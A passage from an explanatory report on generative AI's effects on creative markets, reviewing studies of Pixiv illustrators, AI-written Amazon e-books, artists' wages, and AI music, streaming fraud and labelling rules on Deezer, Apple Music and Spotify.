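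Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this difference the way Goldberg and Lam used the ban on brands. They followed about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who posted on Pixiv before the launch. In the six months after it, the illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to the comic artists'. The drop was 14.3% among illustrators who linked to sites where they sold their work, so those with money at stake cut back more than the hobbyists.

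Few of the existing artists adopted AI themselves. Fewer than 0.5% of the illustrators used it for most of their later posts, so most of the AI pictures came from newcomers. A new illustrator who worked with AI posted about 15 pictures a month, while an existing illustrator posted one or two. The AI pictures weren't unpopular, either. In their first months on the site they received an average of 63 bookmarks a month, compared with 75 for human illustrations. (A bookmark saves a picture to a viewer's collection.)

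After the launch, human illustrations received roughly 30% fewer bookmarks per month than they would have had they followed the same trend as comics. This is dilution measured in attention, and it gives illustrators a reason to post less. The researchers' strongest evidence that competition mattered comes from comparing franchises. Human illustrations lost more bookmarks in franchises where the monthly number of AI pictures was larger relative to the number of illustrations people had posted each month before the launch. On the fitted line, a franchise where AI pictures came to half the earlier human output would lose about 45% of its bookmarks relative to one with no AI pictures. Illustrators' uploads also fell more in franchises with relatively more AI pictures, but this link was weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

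Viewers saved fewer pictures in the franchises with the most AI work. Anger about training data could explain why illustrators posted less in general, but it doesn't explain this drop as easily.

Uploads fell most among the busiest artists. The top 1% of illustrators by output cut their uploads by about 15%, while the least productive half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues suggest that some of the less productive illustrators used AI to help with sketches or details. They also think other studies found larger effects because the losses were concentrated among busy artists. Lin's *Hiding From Generative AI*, for example, found that digital artists on DeviantArt published 21% fewer works after the site added an image generator. DeviantArt also began using members' pictures as training data by default, so some artists may have withheld their work for that reason.

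The Pixiv results cover only the first six months, and they measure posts and bookmarks, not income. The comparison also assumes that AI had little effect on comic artists. If they lost viewers too, the true effect on illustrators was larger than 10.1%. Image generators have since become much better at keeping a character consistent, so comic artists have probably lost most of their protection from AI competition.

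### Three times as many books

Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025, according to *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* by Reimers and Waldfogel (2026). They counted the books through Amazon's search pages, which round large totals. Amazon has disputed the figure, but FlowingData notes that the company wouldn't share its own.

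An earlier version of the paper from May, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, describes the method in full. The researchers ran the first 1,000 words of 48,193 books through Pangram, an AI detector. It found almost no AI writing in books released before 2023, but found some in more than half of those released in 2025. To measure how many people read a book, the researchers counted its Amazon ratings and adjusted for its age. AI books received 61% fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month.

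Most of this gap came from differences in who used AI. First-time authors and authors whose earlier books had found few readers were more likely to use it. The same author's books still did worse when she used AI than when she didn't, but this gap was only a little over a third as large, and it shrank between 2023 and 2025.

In the latest revision, Reimers and Waldfogel find that authors who had published before language models arrived released more books afterward, while their output of books without AI held steady. On average, there was no visible crowd-out, unlike on the stock-image site and Pixiv. One possible reason is that most AI books were too low in quality to be close substitutes. Another is that authors took up AI themselves, which illustrators on Pixiv seldom did.

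Reimers and Waldfogel also used the nested logit to estimate how much the AI books added to consumer surplus, the benefit that buyers get beyond what they pay. In May, they estimated a gain of 7.2% for books released in 2025, although more than half of those books contained AI. The estimated gain is smaller if readers find the books more similar, falling from 9.8% with σ at 0.25 to 3.2% with σ at 0.75. In January, they had put the long-run gain at a quarter to a half, while their latest abstract calls the gain modest and gives no figure. The estimates have changed too much to rely on any exact number, but Reimers and Waldfogel found a gain for readers in every version.

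### Human-written books that earned less

Writers can keep producing books and still earn less from each one. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by the team that ran the blind test of fifty imitated authors, looked for this in daily Amazon sales of 14,419 novels and other works of genre fiction. Nearly all were self-published, and they came out between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the five largest publishers supplied the sales figures. Publishers have an interest in lawsuits over AI training, though this doesn't make the figures wrong.

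The researchers ran the full text of every book through Pangram and sorted the books by how much of it the program flagged:

| AI text detected | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Over the whole period, a book with substantial AI text therefore earned about half as much on average as one with none. But the share of sales going to books with substantial AI text rose from almost zero in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. A few did very well, and the most successful brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales, before Amazon's commission. None of the books had a label saying whether they contained AI text, so a label couldn't put anyone off. Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated text but doesn't pass this on to customers.

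Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of books in the sample that sold copies in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. It would probably have fallen even without AI, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. Every book was new at the start, but many were years old by the end, and older books usually sell less. The catalogue grew 38.3-fold, but it would have grown 13-fold even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter.

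A better comparison counts only each book's revenue from its first pre-orders to 90 days after release. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared books launched in 2023 and 2025 this way, excluding those that sold no copies. Revenue per book fell in six of eight genres. Adding many poor sellers can lower this average even if no other book earns less, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only books with no detected AI text. Among these books, revenue per book fell in seven of the eight genres.

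Kindle Unlimited may make the effect stronger. Its subscribers pay a flat monthly fee to borrow as many books as they like, and authors share a common fund, much as musicians do on streaming services. In genres with more titles on Kindle Unlimited, human-written books' lead over AI books was about 8 percentage points smaller in both sales and revenue. Borrowing another book costs subscribers nothing extra, so they may be more willing to try an unknown one.

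### What the two book studies can show about cause

Neither study of books has as good a comparison as the ban on AI pictures of brands provides. Reimers and Waldfogel follow established authors over time, allowing for how output usually changes over a career. Their results are good evidence that these authors didn't quit in large numbers, but can't show how much they would have written without AI, because every author in the data lived through its arrival.

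Chakrabarty and colleagues call their comparisons associational. Revenue per human-written book fell as AI books multiplied, but another change between 2023 and 2025, such as in prices or readers' spending, might explain the fall. They argue that a general decline is unlikely because revenue per human-written book rose by 35% in fantasy and horror, the genre that AI reached latest and least. Dilution would explain this exception, but so would a fashion for fantasy novels, and one genre out of eight is weak evidence. Revenue per book for all three groups also rose in 2024, when AI books were already spreading, before falling in 2025. If dilution was the main cause, growing demand must have offset its effect in 2024.

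In the same study, human-written books held 88% of the top 25 places in genres and months with the fewest AI books, and 63% in those with the most. Part of this difference is automatic, because the list has only 25 places and every AI book that enters pushes another book out. Losing a place is still a real loss for authors whose readers find books through bestseller lists.

The two studies also disagree about how human-written books are doing. In the May version of Reimers and Waldfogel's paper, these books attracted about as many readers as before, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found that they earned less. Some of the disagreement probably comes from what each team measured. Reimers and Waldfogel used ratings for e-books of all kinds, including cookbooks and travel guides, and estimated how many ratings each book would have after six years. Chakrabarty and colleagues used revenue from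 genre fiction in its first few months. Novels could find as many readers as before but earn less because their authors had to cut prices. Sales could also have fallen only in the crowded genres, which would barely change an average over thirty categories.

The findings on output and revenue are easier to reconcile. Most self-published authors have always earned little, and many would keep writing for less. Crowd-out could then appear years after dilution, when authors who had hoped to live from their books give up. Or 2023 may simply have been a good year for genre fiction. Sales data for the same genres from several years before 2023 would help settle this, but Chakrabarty and colleagues' data cover only books released since then.

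### Market dilution in *Kadrey v. Meta*

Evidence of dilution also matters in court. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and one of the four factors judges consider is the effect on the market for the original work. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria suggested that this factor could decide whether companies may train models on copyrighted books, because large numbers of competing AI books might reduce a novel's earnings even if none of them copied it. The US Copyright Office has endorsed the same theory. But the writers who sued Meta had not given Chhabria evidence that competing AI books were reducing their sales.

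Chakrabarty and colleagues offer their results as an answer to his question. The results fit his guess that AI would hurt unknown writers most, since nearly all the books in the sample were self-published. They are much weaker evidence about the sales of well-known, traditionally published authors, who are more likely to sue.

Lost sales also aren't enough to win such a case. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that competition without copying doesn't infringe copyright. If a company trained a model only on books whose copyright had expired, and its users flooded Amazon with thrillers, living authors could lose just as much money and would have no claim. The plaintiffs therefore have to connect their losses to the copying of their books.

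The researchers give some evidence for such a connection. They searched the books for phrases of five or more words that appear in at most five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a very large sample of the internet. Such phrases made up 45% of the 50 best-selling books with substantial AI text, 38% of the 50 best-selling books without any, and 19% of prize-winning and prize-nominated literary fiction. Successful AI books seem to draw heavily on the language of other books, but so do successful human-written genre novels, and the measure can't show that a model copied any particular author.

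Goldberg and Lam studied a stock-image site and concluded that AI images replace human ones in the market, which helps artists who want payment for training data. They also found that the AI images differed from those already on the site, which helps companies argue that their models make something new.

### Artists' jobs and pay

National statistics have so far shown less harm than data from individual marketplaces. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) compares artistic occupations in the United States from 2017 to 2024, using government data on wages, jobs and households. It ranks the occupations by exposure, the share of their tasks that a language model could do or help with. Fox Business' *How AI exposure is reshaping jobs in creative fields* reports scores of about 0.04 for dancers, 0.18 for actors and 0.5 for producers and directors.

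In *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, Makridis found little sign that earnings fell behind in occupations more exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, as would be expected if AI were already replacing artists on a large scale. The differences in earnings were close to zero or slightly positive. The employment results were less clear, and in some of his analyses, jobs in the more exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023. Exposure was more clearly connected with changes in hours than in pay, perhaps because artists were producing and revising more drafts. Artists who used AI mostly used it for early work, such as ideas and drafts.

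These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in artists' incomes, but they could miss a lot. The data end in 2024, before the newest models, and the exposure scores cover language models, not programs that make pictures or songs. Comparing some artists with others also can't reveal a loss that they all share. An illustrator who switches to another job no longer counts as an artist, so average earnings can hold steady while people leave the profession. The mixed results on employment therefore deserve more attention than the reassuring ones on pay.

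Newer research on the whole economy is less comforting. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) used one of the same government wage surveys to study all kinds of work. It found that wages in jobs among the most exposed to AI fell by 4.9% relative to wages in jobs among the least exposed, with no detectable change in employment. Artists may follow the same pattern later, or they may differ because many are self-employed.

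The national figures and the marketplace studies can also both be right, because the national figures average over many kinds of artists and the marketplace studies look at particular ones. The occupations that Makridis studied include salaried art directors, as well as dancers, whom no image generator can replace. A photographer who depends on selling stock images could lose a quarter of her sales without visibly changing the average.

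## AI songs on streaming services and in the charts

Deezer now receives about nine times as many AI songs each month as Amazon receives e-books of every kind, but Deezer's customers seldom play these songs. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the service received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, more than half of all new music on peak days. *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (McEvoy, 2025) gives Deezer's estimate from fourteen months earlier as about 20,000 a day, or 18% of uploads.

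These figures imply that uploads of other music hardly changed, at roughly 90,000 tracks a day in both years. The numbers are rounded, and any AI track that Deezer failed to detect counts as human-made. Still, they show no sign that musicians have stopped releasing songs the way some illustrators on Pixiv stopped posting pictures.

On Deezer, fully AI-generated tracks get between 1% and 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. On Apple Music, too, AI tracks make up a much larger share of the music delivered than of the music played. According to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*, Oliver Schusser, who runs the service, said in an April 2026 interview that more than a third of the tracks it receives are "100% AI". RouteNote quotes him as calling their use "really tiny" and, with some rounding, below 0.5%. In an open letter to the industry on 20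 May, Apple put AI music at "significantly less than 1%" of plays, according to Music In Africa's *Apple Music outlines AI measures in industry letter*.

### How fake plays take money from musicians

Most streaming services pay musicians from a pro-rata royalty pool. The service sets aside part of its revenue and divides it among tracks by their share of all paid plays. If the fund is $R$ and track $i$ has $s_i$ paid plays, then

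$$\text{payout}_i = R \times \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

A fake play adds nothing to the fund, so whatever it earns comes from everyone else's share. US prosecutors accused Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, of taking more than $10 million this way with hundreds of thousands of AI songs and many bots. Their 2024 indictment quotes Smith's calculation, in which 1,040 accounts each play about 636 songs a day at half a cent a play, for a total of 661,440 plays and about $3,300 a day.

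The services would have noticed if all those plays had gone to one song by an unknown singer, but spread over 200,000 songs, they come to about three plays per song per day. Smith therefore needed a huge number of songs, whether or not anyone liked them. According to McEvoy, fraudsters now generally work this way, uploading millions of songs and playing each a few thousand times.

Deezer excludes fraudulent streams from payment. Suppose that AI tracks get 2% of streams and that 85% of these are fraudulent. Deezer also found that 8% of all streams in 2025, on any kind of track, were fraudulent. For an invented fund of €100 million, the sums are:

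| Type of play | Share of streams | Payout if every stream counts | Payout after removing fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine plays of human tracks | 91.7% | €91.7m | €99.7m |
| Fraudulent plays of human tracks | 6.3% | €6.3m | €0 |
| Genuine plays of AI tracks | 0.3% | €0.3m | €0.3m |
| Fraudulent plays of AI tracks | 1.7% | €1.7m | €0 |

AI tracks end up with about 0.3% of the money instead of 2%. Across Deezer's range, their share would be between about 0.2% and 0.5%. Fake plays of human tracks would cost honest musicians almost four times as much as fake plays of AI tracks, so AI has added to an old problem.

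The calculation is rough because it combines fraud rates from 2025 with a share of streams from 2026, and because "up to 85%" is a maximum. If only half of the AI streams were fraudulent, AI tracks would keep about 1.1% of the fund. Deezer also departs from the simple formula by paying much less for a user's plays beyond the first 1,000. At the rate in Smith's calculation, a bot would reach that limit on its second day.

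Morgan Hayduk, whose company Beatdapp detects streaming fraud, told McEvoy that the industry was losing "a billion dollars minimum". He estimates that each percentage point of the market is worth about $200 million, so that loss would be 5% of the market. This is plausible for all fraud if other services are like Deezer and fail to catch most of it. It is too high for AI tracks alone, which account for at most 3% of plays on Deezer, even before it removes the fake ones.

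Other services may differ from Deezer, however. 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’* reports that Apple excluded about 2 billion manipulated streams in 2025 and puts manipulation at less than 0.5% of plays, compared with Deezer's 8%. Apple Music has no free tier, which makes bots more expensive to run there, but it may also detect fewer of them.

Removing fake plays from the royalty pool doesn't undo all the harm they do. McEvoy notes that they distort both the recommendations that help listeners find new artists and the data musicians use to plan tours. Warner Music's David Sandler complains that the money his company spends on fighting fraud can't be spent on discovering artists.

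### Why few plays don't prove low demand

AI songs make up a third of Apple's uploads but less than 0.5% of its plays. This 67-fold gap exaggerates how unpopular they are, because new songs of any kind compete with decades of old ones. In the United States, about three quarters of streams go to music more than 18 months old. If Apple's customers listen the same way, new music gets about a quarter of plays, and AI songs would get around 8% of all plays if they did as well as other new songs. They get less than 0.5%, so they still do at least 17 times worse.

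AppleMagazine, citing Billboard, reports that 65% of the AI songs on Apple Music have never been played. Many human songs do little better. Of the 184 million tracks Luminate counted on streaming services in 2023, about a quarter had no plays that year and 86% had a thousand or fewer. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, since the first covers one service and the second covers many, but an unknown songwriter can expect very few listeners with or without AI.

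Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and says this is why they get so few plays. Marcus Schmahl of the music technology site Gearnews explains that Apple's labelling policy doesn't remove AI songs from recommendations or reduce their payouts. Apple's figure of under 0.5% is still close to the roughly 0.3% that remains on Deezer after fraud is removed, so exclusion can't be the whole explanation, although Apple's recommendations may also favour artists who already have an audience.

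Neither company can count AI songs that it fails to detect. Deezer's software looks for traces that generators leave in the sound, most of which people can't hear. The company says it misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. If 90,000 AI tracks and 90,000 human tracks arrived in a day, it would miss about 180 of the AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine of the human ones. Its error rate could be higher for a new generator. Deezer will recommend the AI songs it misses like any other songs, which gives them an advantage over those it detects.

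Software that analyses sound can't detect lyrics that ChatGPT wrote and a person sang. Even if half the songs on a service had such lyrics, the measured AI share of plays would stay the same. These figures are good evidence that AI singers haven't replaced human ones on streaming services, but they can't show whether language models have taken work from lyricists.

They also leave out songs that people make and play on Suno itself. Someone who spends an evening listening to her own Suno songs may be listening to less of other people's music, but neither Apple nor Deezer would count those plays.

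### Five AI acts that found an audience

In June 2025 a folk-rock band called the Velvet Sundown appeared on Spotify with pictures of its four members. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* reports more than 850,000 monthly listeners for the band, and DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) reports a million. A man claiming to be the band's spokesman told *Rolling Stone* that the songs came from Suno, then admitted he had no connection to the band. The band's profile later described it as a "synthetic music project" under human direction, but did not make clear who had written the lyrics.

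Early listeners had no reliable way of knowing any of this, though many later ones probably came because of the mystery. The monthly listener count includes anyone who has played at least one of the band's songs in the past 28 days, so it measures how many people the band reached, not how many liked it.

In November 2025, "Walk My Walk" by the country act Breaking Rust topped Billboard's chart of country downloads with about 3,000 sales. DW describes the act as entirely AI-generated, including the instruments, vocals and the singer's image. The credits name a songwriter, Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor, but don't show how much of the lyric he wrote. Few people still buy downloads, and at the usual price of $1.29, anyone could have bought enough copies to reach the top for less than $4,000. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the chart is poor evidence of wide popularity, and it doesn't measure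 how many buyers knew that the singer didn't exist.

"How Was I Supposed to Know?" by Xania Monet, an AI avatar created by the poet Telisha Jones, reached number 30 on a Billboard chart of adult R&B radio. That chart counts plays by radio stations, so it reflects what programmers expected their listeners to like. The programmers could easily have known that Monet was an AI avatar, because news outlets had already reported it. Hallwood Media knew this when it signed Jones for a reported $3 million.

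The evidence about Sienna Rose, a soul singer, is less certain. In January 2026 she had three songs on a Spotify viral chart, which lists songs that are spreading quickly rather than those with the most plays. Deezer's software had flagged many of her tracks as AI. Her profile didn't mention AI, and she had no record of concerts. Nobody had established who wrote the lyrics, so her popularity is better evidence that listeners will play a song without knowing who made it than of what AI can write.

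The Swedish song "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know you're not mine"), credited to a singer called Jacub, was a bigger hit. It topped Spotify's Swedish chart in January 2026 and had around five million streams. After a journalist found no trace of a real Jacub, the people behind the song acknowledged that AI had generated the voice and some of the music. They described themselves as experienced songwriters and producers who had used AI as a tool. Spotify's chart counts plays, and many people played the song before they could have known AI was involved. Sweden's official chart did not include the song because the chart's rules exclude songs made mainly with AI.

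Of these five, only Jacub had the most-played song in a country. Professionals worked on that song, much as a poet worked on Monet's. If the professionals' account is accurate, the song shows that an AI voice can replace the singer on a national hit, but not that a model can write such a hit from a one-line prompt. Five famous examples are also a poor guide to the usual result, because millions of AI songs attracted little attention.

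### Labels, recommendations and chart rules

All five acts found their listeners before the largest services had adopted their present rules, which differ in what they count as AI:

| Service | How it identifies AI | What it tells listeners | Whether it recommends AI music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Software that analyses the sound | A tag on the album | No, if AI generated the whole track |
| Apple Music | Declarations by labels and distributors, plus its own software | A "Made With AI" label, announced in August 2026 | Yes |
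| Spotify | Declarations by artists, plus reviews of their profiles | An "AI Persona" badge on the artist | Not if the artist is an AI persona, unless the listener follows it |

Deezer's rules are the strictest of the three. In July 2026 the company announced that it would take down AI tracks used for fraud and those with no streams for six months. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) describes a promised switch that would hide AI music from a user's search results by the end of the year. By August, Deezer had excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations.

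Apple relies more on people to declare their use of AI. Its tags, introduced in March, cover artwork, sound recordings, videos and compositions, which include lyrics. A songwriter who used ChatGPT for a whole verse should therefore declare it even if she sang the verse herself. But MacRumors' *Apple Music Rolling Out Disclosure Tags for AI-Made Songs* (2026) reports that when a tag was missing, Apple assumed no AI was used. Apple has since made the tags compulsory, but iGeeksBlog's *Apple Music will show ‘Made With AI’ labels on songs* notes that Apple hadn't said what would happen to anyone who left them out. Apple's software can detect some undeclared AI recordings, but the company has to rely on songwriters to disclose AI-written lyrics.

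Spotify says its badge concerns the artist's public identity, not how the music was made. Spotify looks for lifelike faces and names that don't belong to a real person, starting with artists who have larger audiences. Xania Monet could therefore get a badge and lose her recommendations, even though a poet wrote her lyrics. A man who typed "sad country song" and uploaded the result under his own name and photograph would keep his recommendations. Spotify has separate credits for AI use in the music, but it relies on artists to disclose that use voluntarily.

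Spotify's rule makes more sense as a way to prevent deception than as a way to protect musicians' jobs. Spotify introduced it because listeners disliked discovering that an artist who looked human wasn't. A European Union law that took effect in August has a similar purpose. It requires people who use AI to make deepfakes, including audio that imitates a real artist's voice, to label them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new ‘AI Persona’ badge*. The law could help with one of the complaints the singer SZA made in an interview quoted by Michigan Public, about AI covers of songs by Olivia Dean.

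Spotify's enforcement figures are hard to interpret. In *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, McNeal (2026) reports that Spotify has kept more than 50 million tracks out of recommendations and removed over 75 million from the service. Both totals include spam that has nothing to do with AI. EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) adds that Spotify didn't say what period the 75 million covers, and the company had already announced the same number in September 2025.

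Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, took the simpler approach of banning AI music in January 2026, according to *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026). The ban covers music made wholly or in substantial part by AI, so a band can still use AI for minor tasks. Bandcamp has less to lose from a ban than a service that sells background listening, because many of its customers go there to support a particular musician.

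Charts differ on whether to list AI songs. Billboard listed both Breaking Rust and Xania Monet in 2025, while Sweden's official chart rejected Jacub. Deezer says Billboard now uses Deezer's software to determine which charting songs are AI-generated. A chart can identify these songs without excluding them, but 60% of the streaming users in Deezer's latest survey wanted fully AI-generated songs kept out of the main charts. Excluding them protects human artists' publicity but makes the chart a less accurate record of what people play.

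### Background music, fans and concerts

Background listeners paid little attention to who made their music long before Suno existed. In 2024 the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* revealed that a Swedish composer, Johan Röhr, had released music on Spotify under more than 650 invented names and had about 15 billion streams. Much of it was quiet instrumental music on playlists for relaxing or concentrating. Listeners who didn't notice that one man had made all this music are unlikely to notice if a program makes similar music.

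The same is true of library music, which companies license for adverts, videos and television. A producer who needs forty seconds of cheerful guitar cares about the mood, the price and the risk of being sued, and is choosing for viewers who will never learn the track's title. This is the market where AI music most resembles the stock images that took sales from photographers and illustrators. Many composers also rely on this work to earn a living between more personal projects. Mark Henry Phillips, a musician and audio producer quoted by DW, says of his ability to work in any style that "my special skill just isn't that special anymore".

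Barmack (2026) argues in *Apple Music's Big AI Test* that people fall in love with artists, not just songs. Philippe Pasquier, who directs a creative AI lab at Simon Fraser University, told DW that some AI systems are starting to supply the look, attitude and personality that fans like in a musician. Sophia Omarji, a music psychologist, doubts that this will be enough, because someone who looks into an AI artist finds no real story behind it.

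Hatsune Miku is partial evidence for Pasquier's view. She is the cartoon mascot of a Japanese voice synthesizer that went on sale in 2007, and thousands of people attend concerts where a projection of her sings with a live band, though they all know she isn't real. But people wrote her songs, and many of those songwriters were amateurs in the same fan community as the audience. Her popularity shows that fans can love an artificial singer, but not that they would care as much if no person had written her songs.

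Concerts also offer things that a recording can't, such as being in the same room as Taylor Swift or singing along with sixty thousand other people. AI songs don't compete directly with that, but they can make it harder to become an artist whom people will pay to see. Young bands used to build an audience partly by appearing on playlists. If AI music fills the playlists of quiet music, these bands lose some income and some chances of being discovered before they can fill even a small hall. Established stars would still draw crowds, so it would take years for anyone to notice a shortage of new ones.

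### The forecast for 2028

The most widely quoted forecast of musicians' losses comes from a study by CISAC, the international confederation of royalty societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. According to Deezer, which took part in the study, nearly 25% of creators' revenues are at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion. CISAC's members collect royalties and want AI companies to pay for training data, so they benefit from an alarming number, and so does Deezer.

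The study, published in December 2024, projected that by 2028 AI music would take about 20% of streaming services' revenue and about 60% of music libraries' revenue. The streaming projection looks much too high. If AI music's share of revenue is close to its share of plays, that share would have to grow fortyfold in about two years, even starting from Apple's upper limit of 0.5%. The study also assumed that the rules would stay roughly the same, but Deezer and Spotify have since stopped recommending much of this music. They could reverse those decisions, particularly if AI tracks became cheaper for them than human ones.

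Any such forecast must also assume how much of the money that goes to AI music would otherwise have gone to human artists. On a streaming service, nearly all of it would have, because subscribers pay the same fee whatever they play and all tracks are paid from one fund. In library music, human artists could lose less than AI music earns, because someone who adds a free AI tune to a holiday video might otherwise have used no music.

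The projection of 60% for music libraries is easier to believe, because their buyers seldom care who made a track and streaming services' rules don't apply. It is also harder to check, because nobody publishes how many advertisers and supermarkets have stopped paying composers, whereas Deezer and Apple publish how often people play AI songs.
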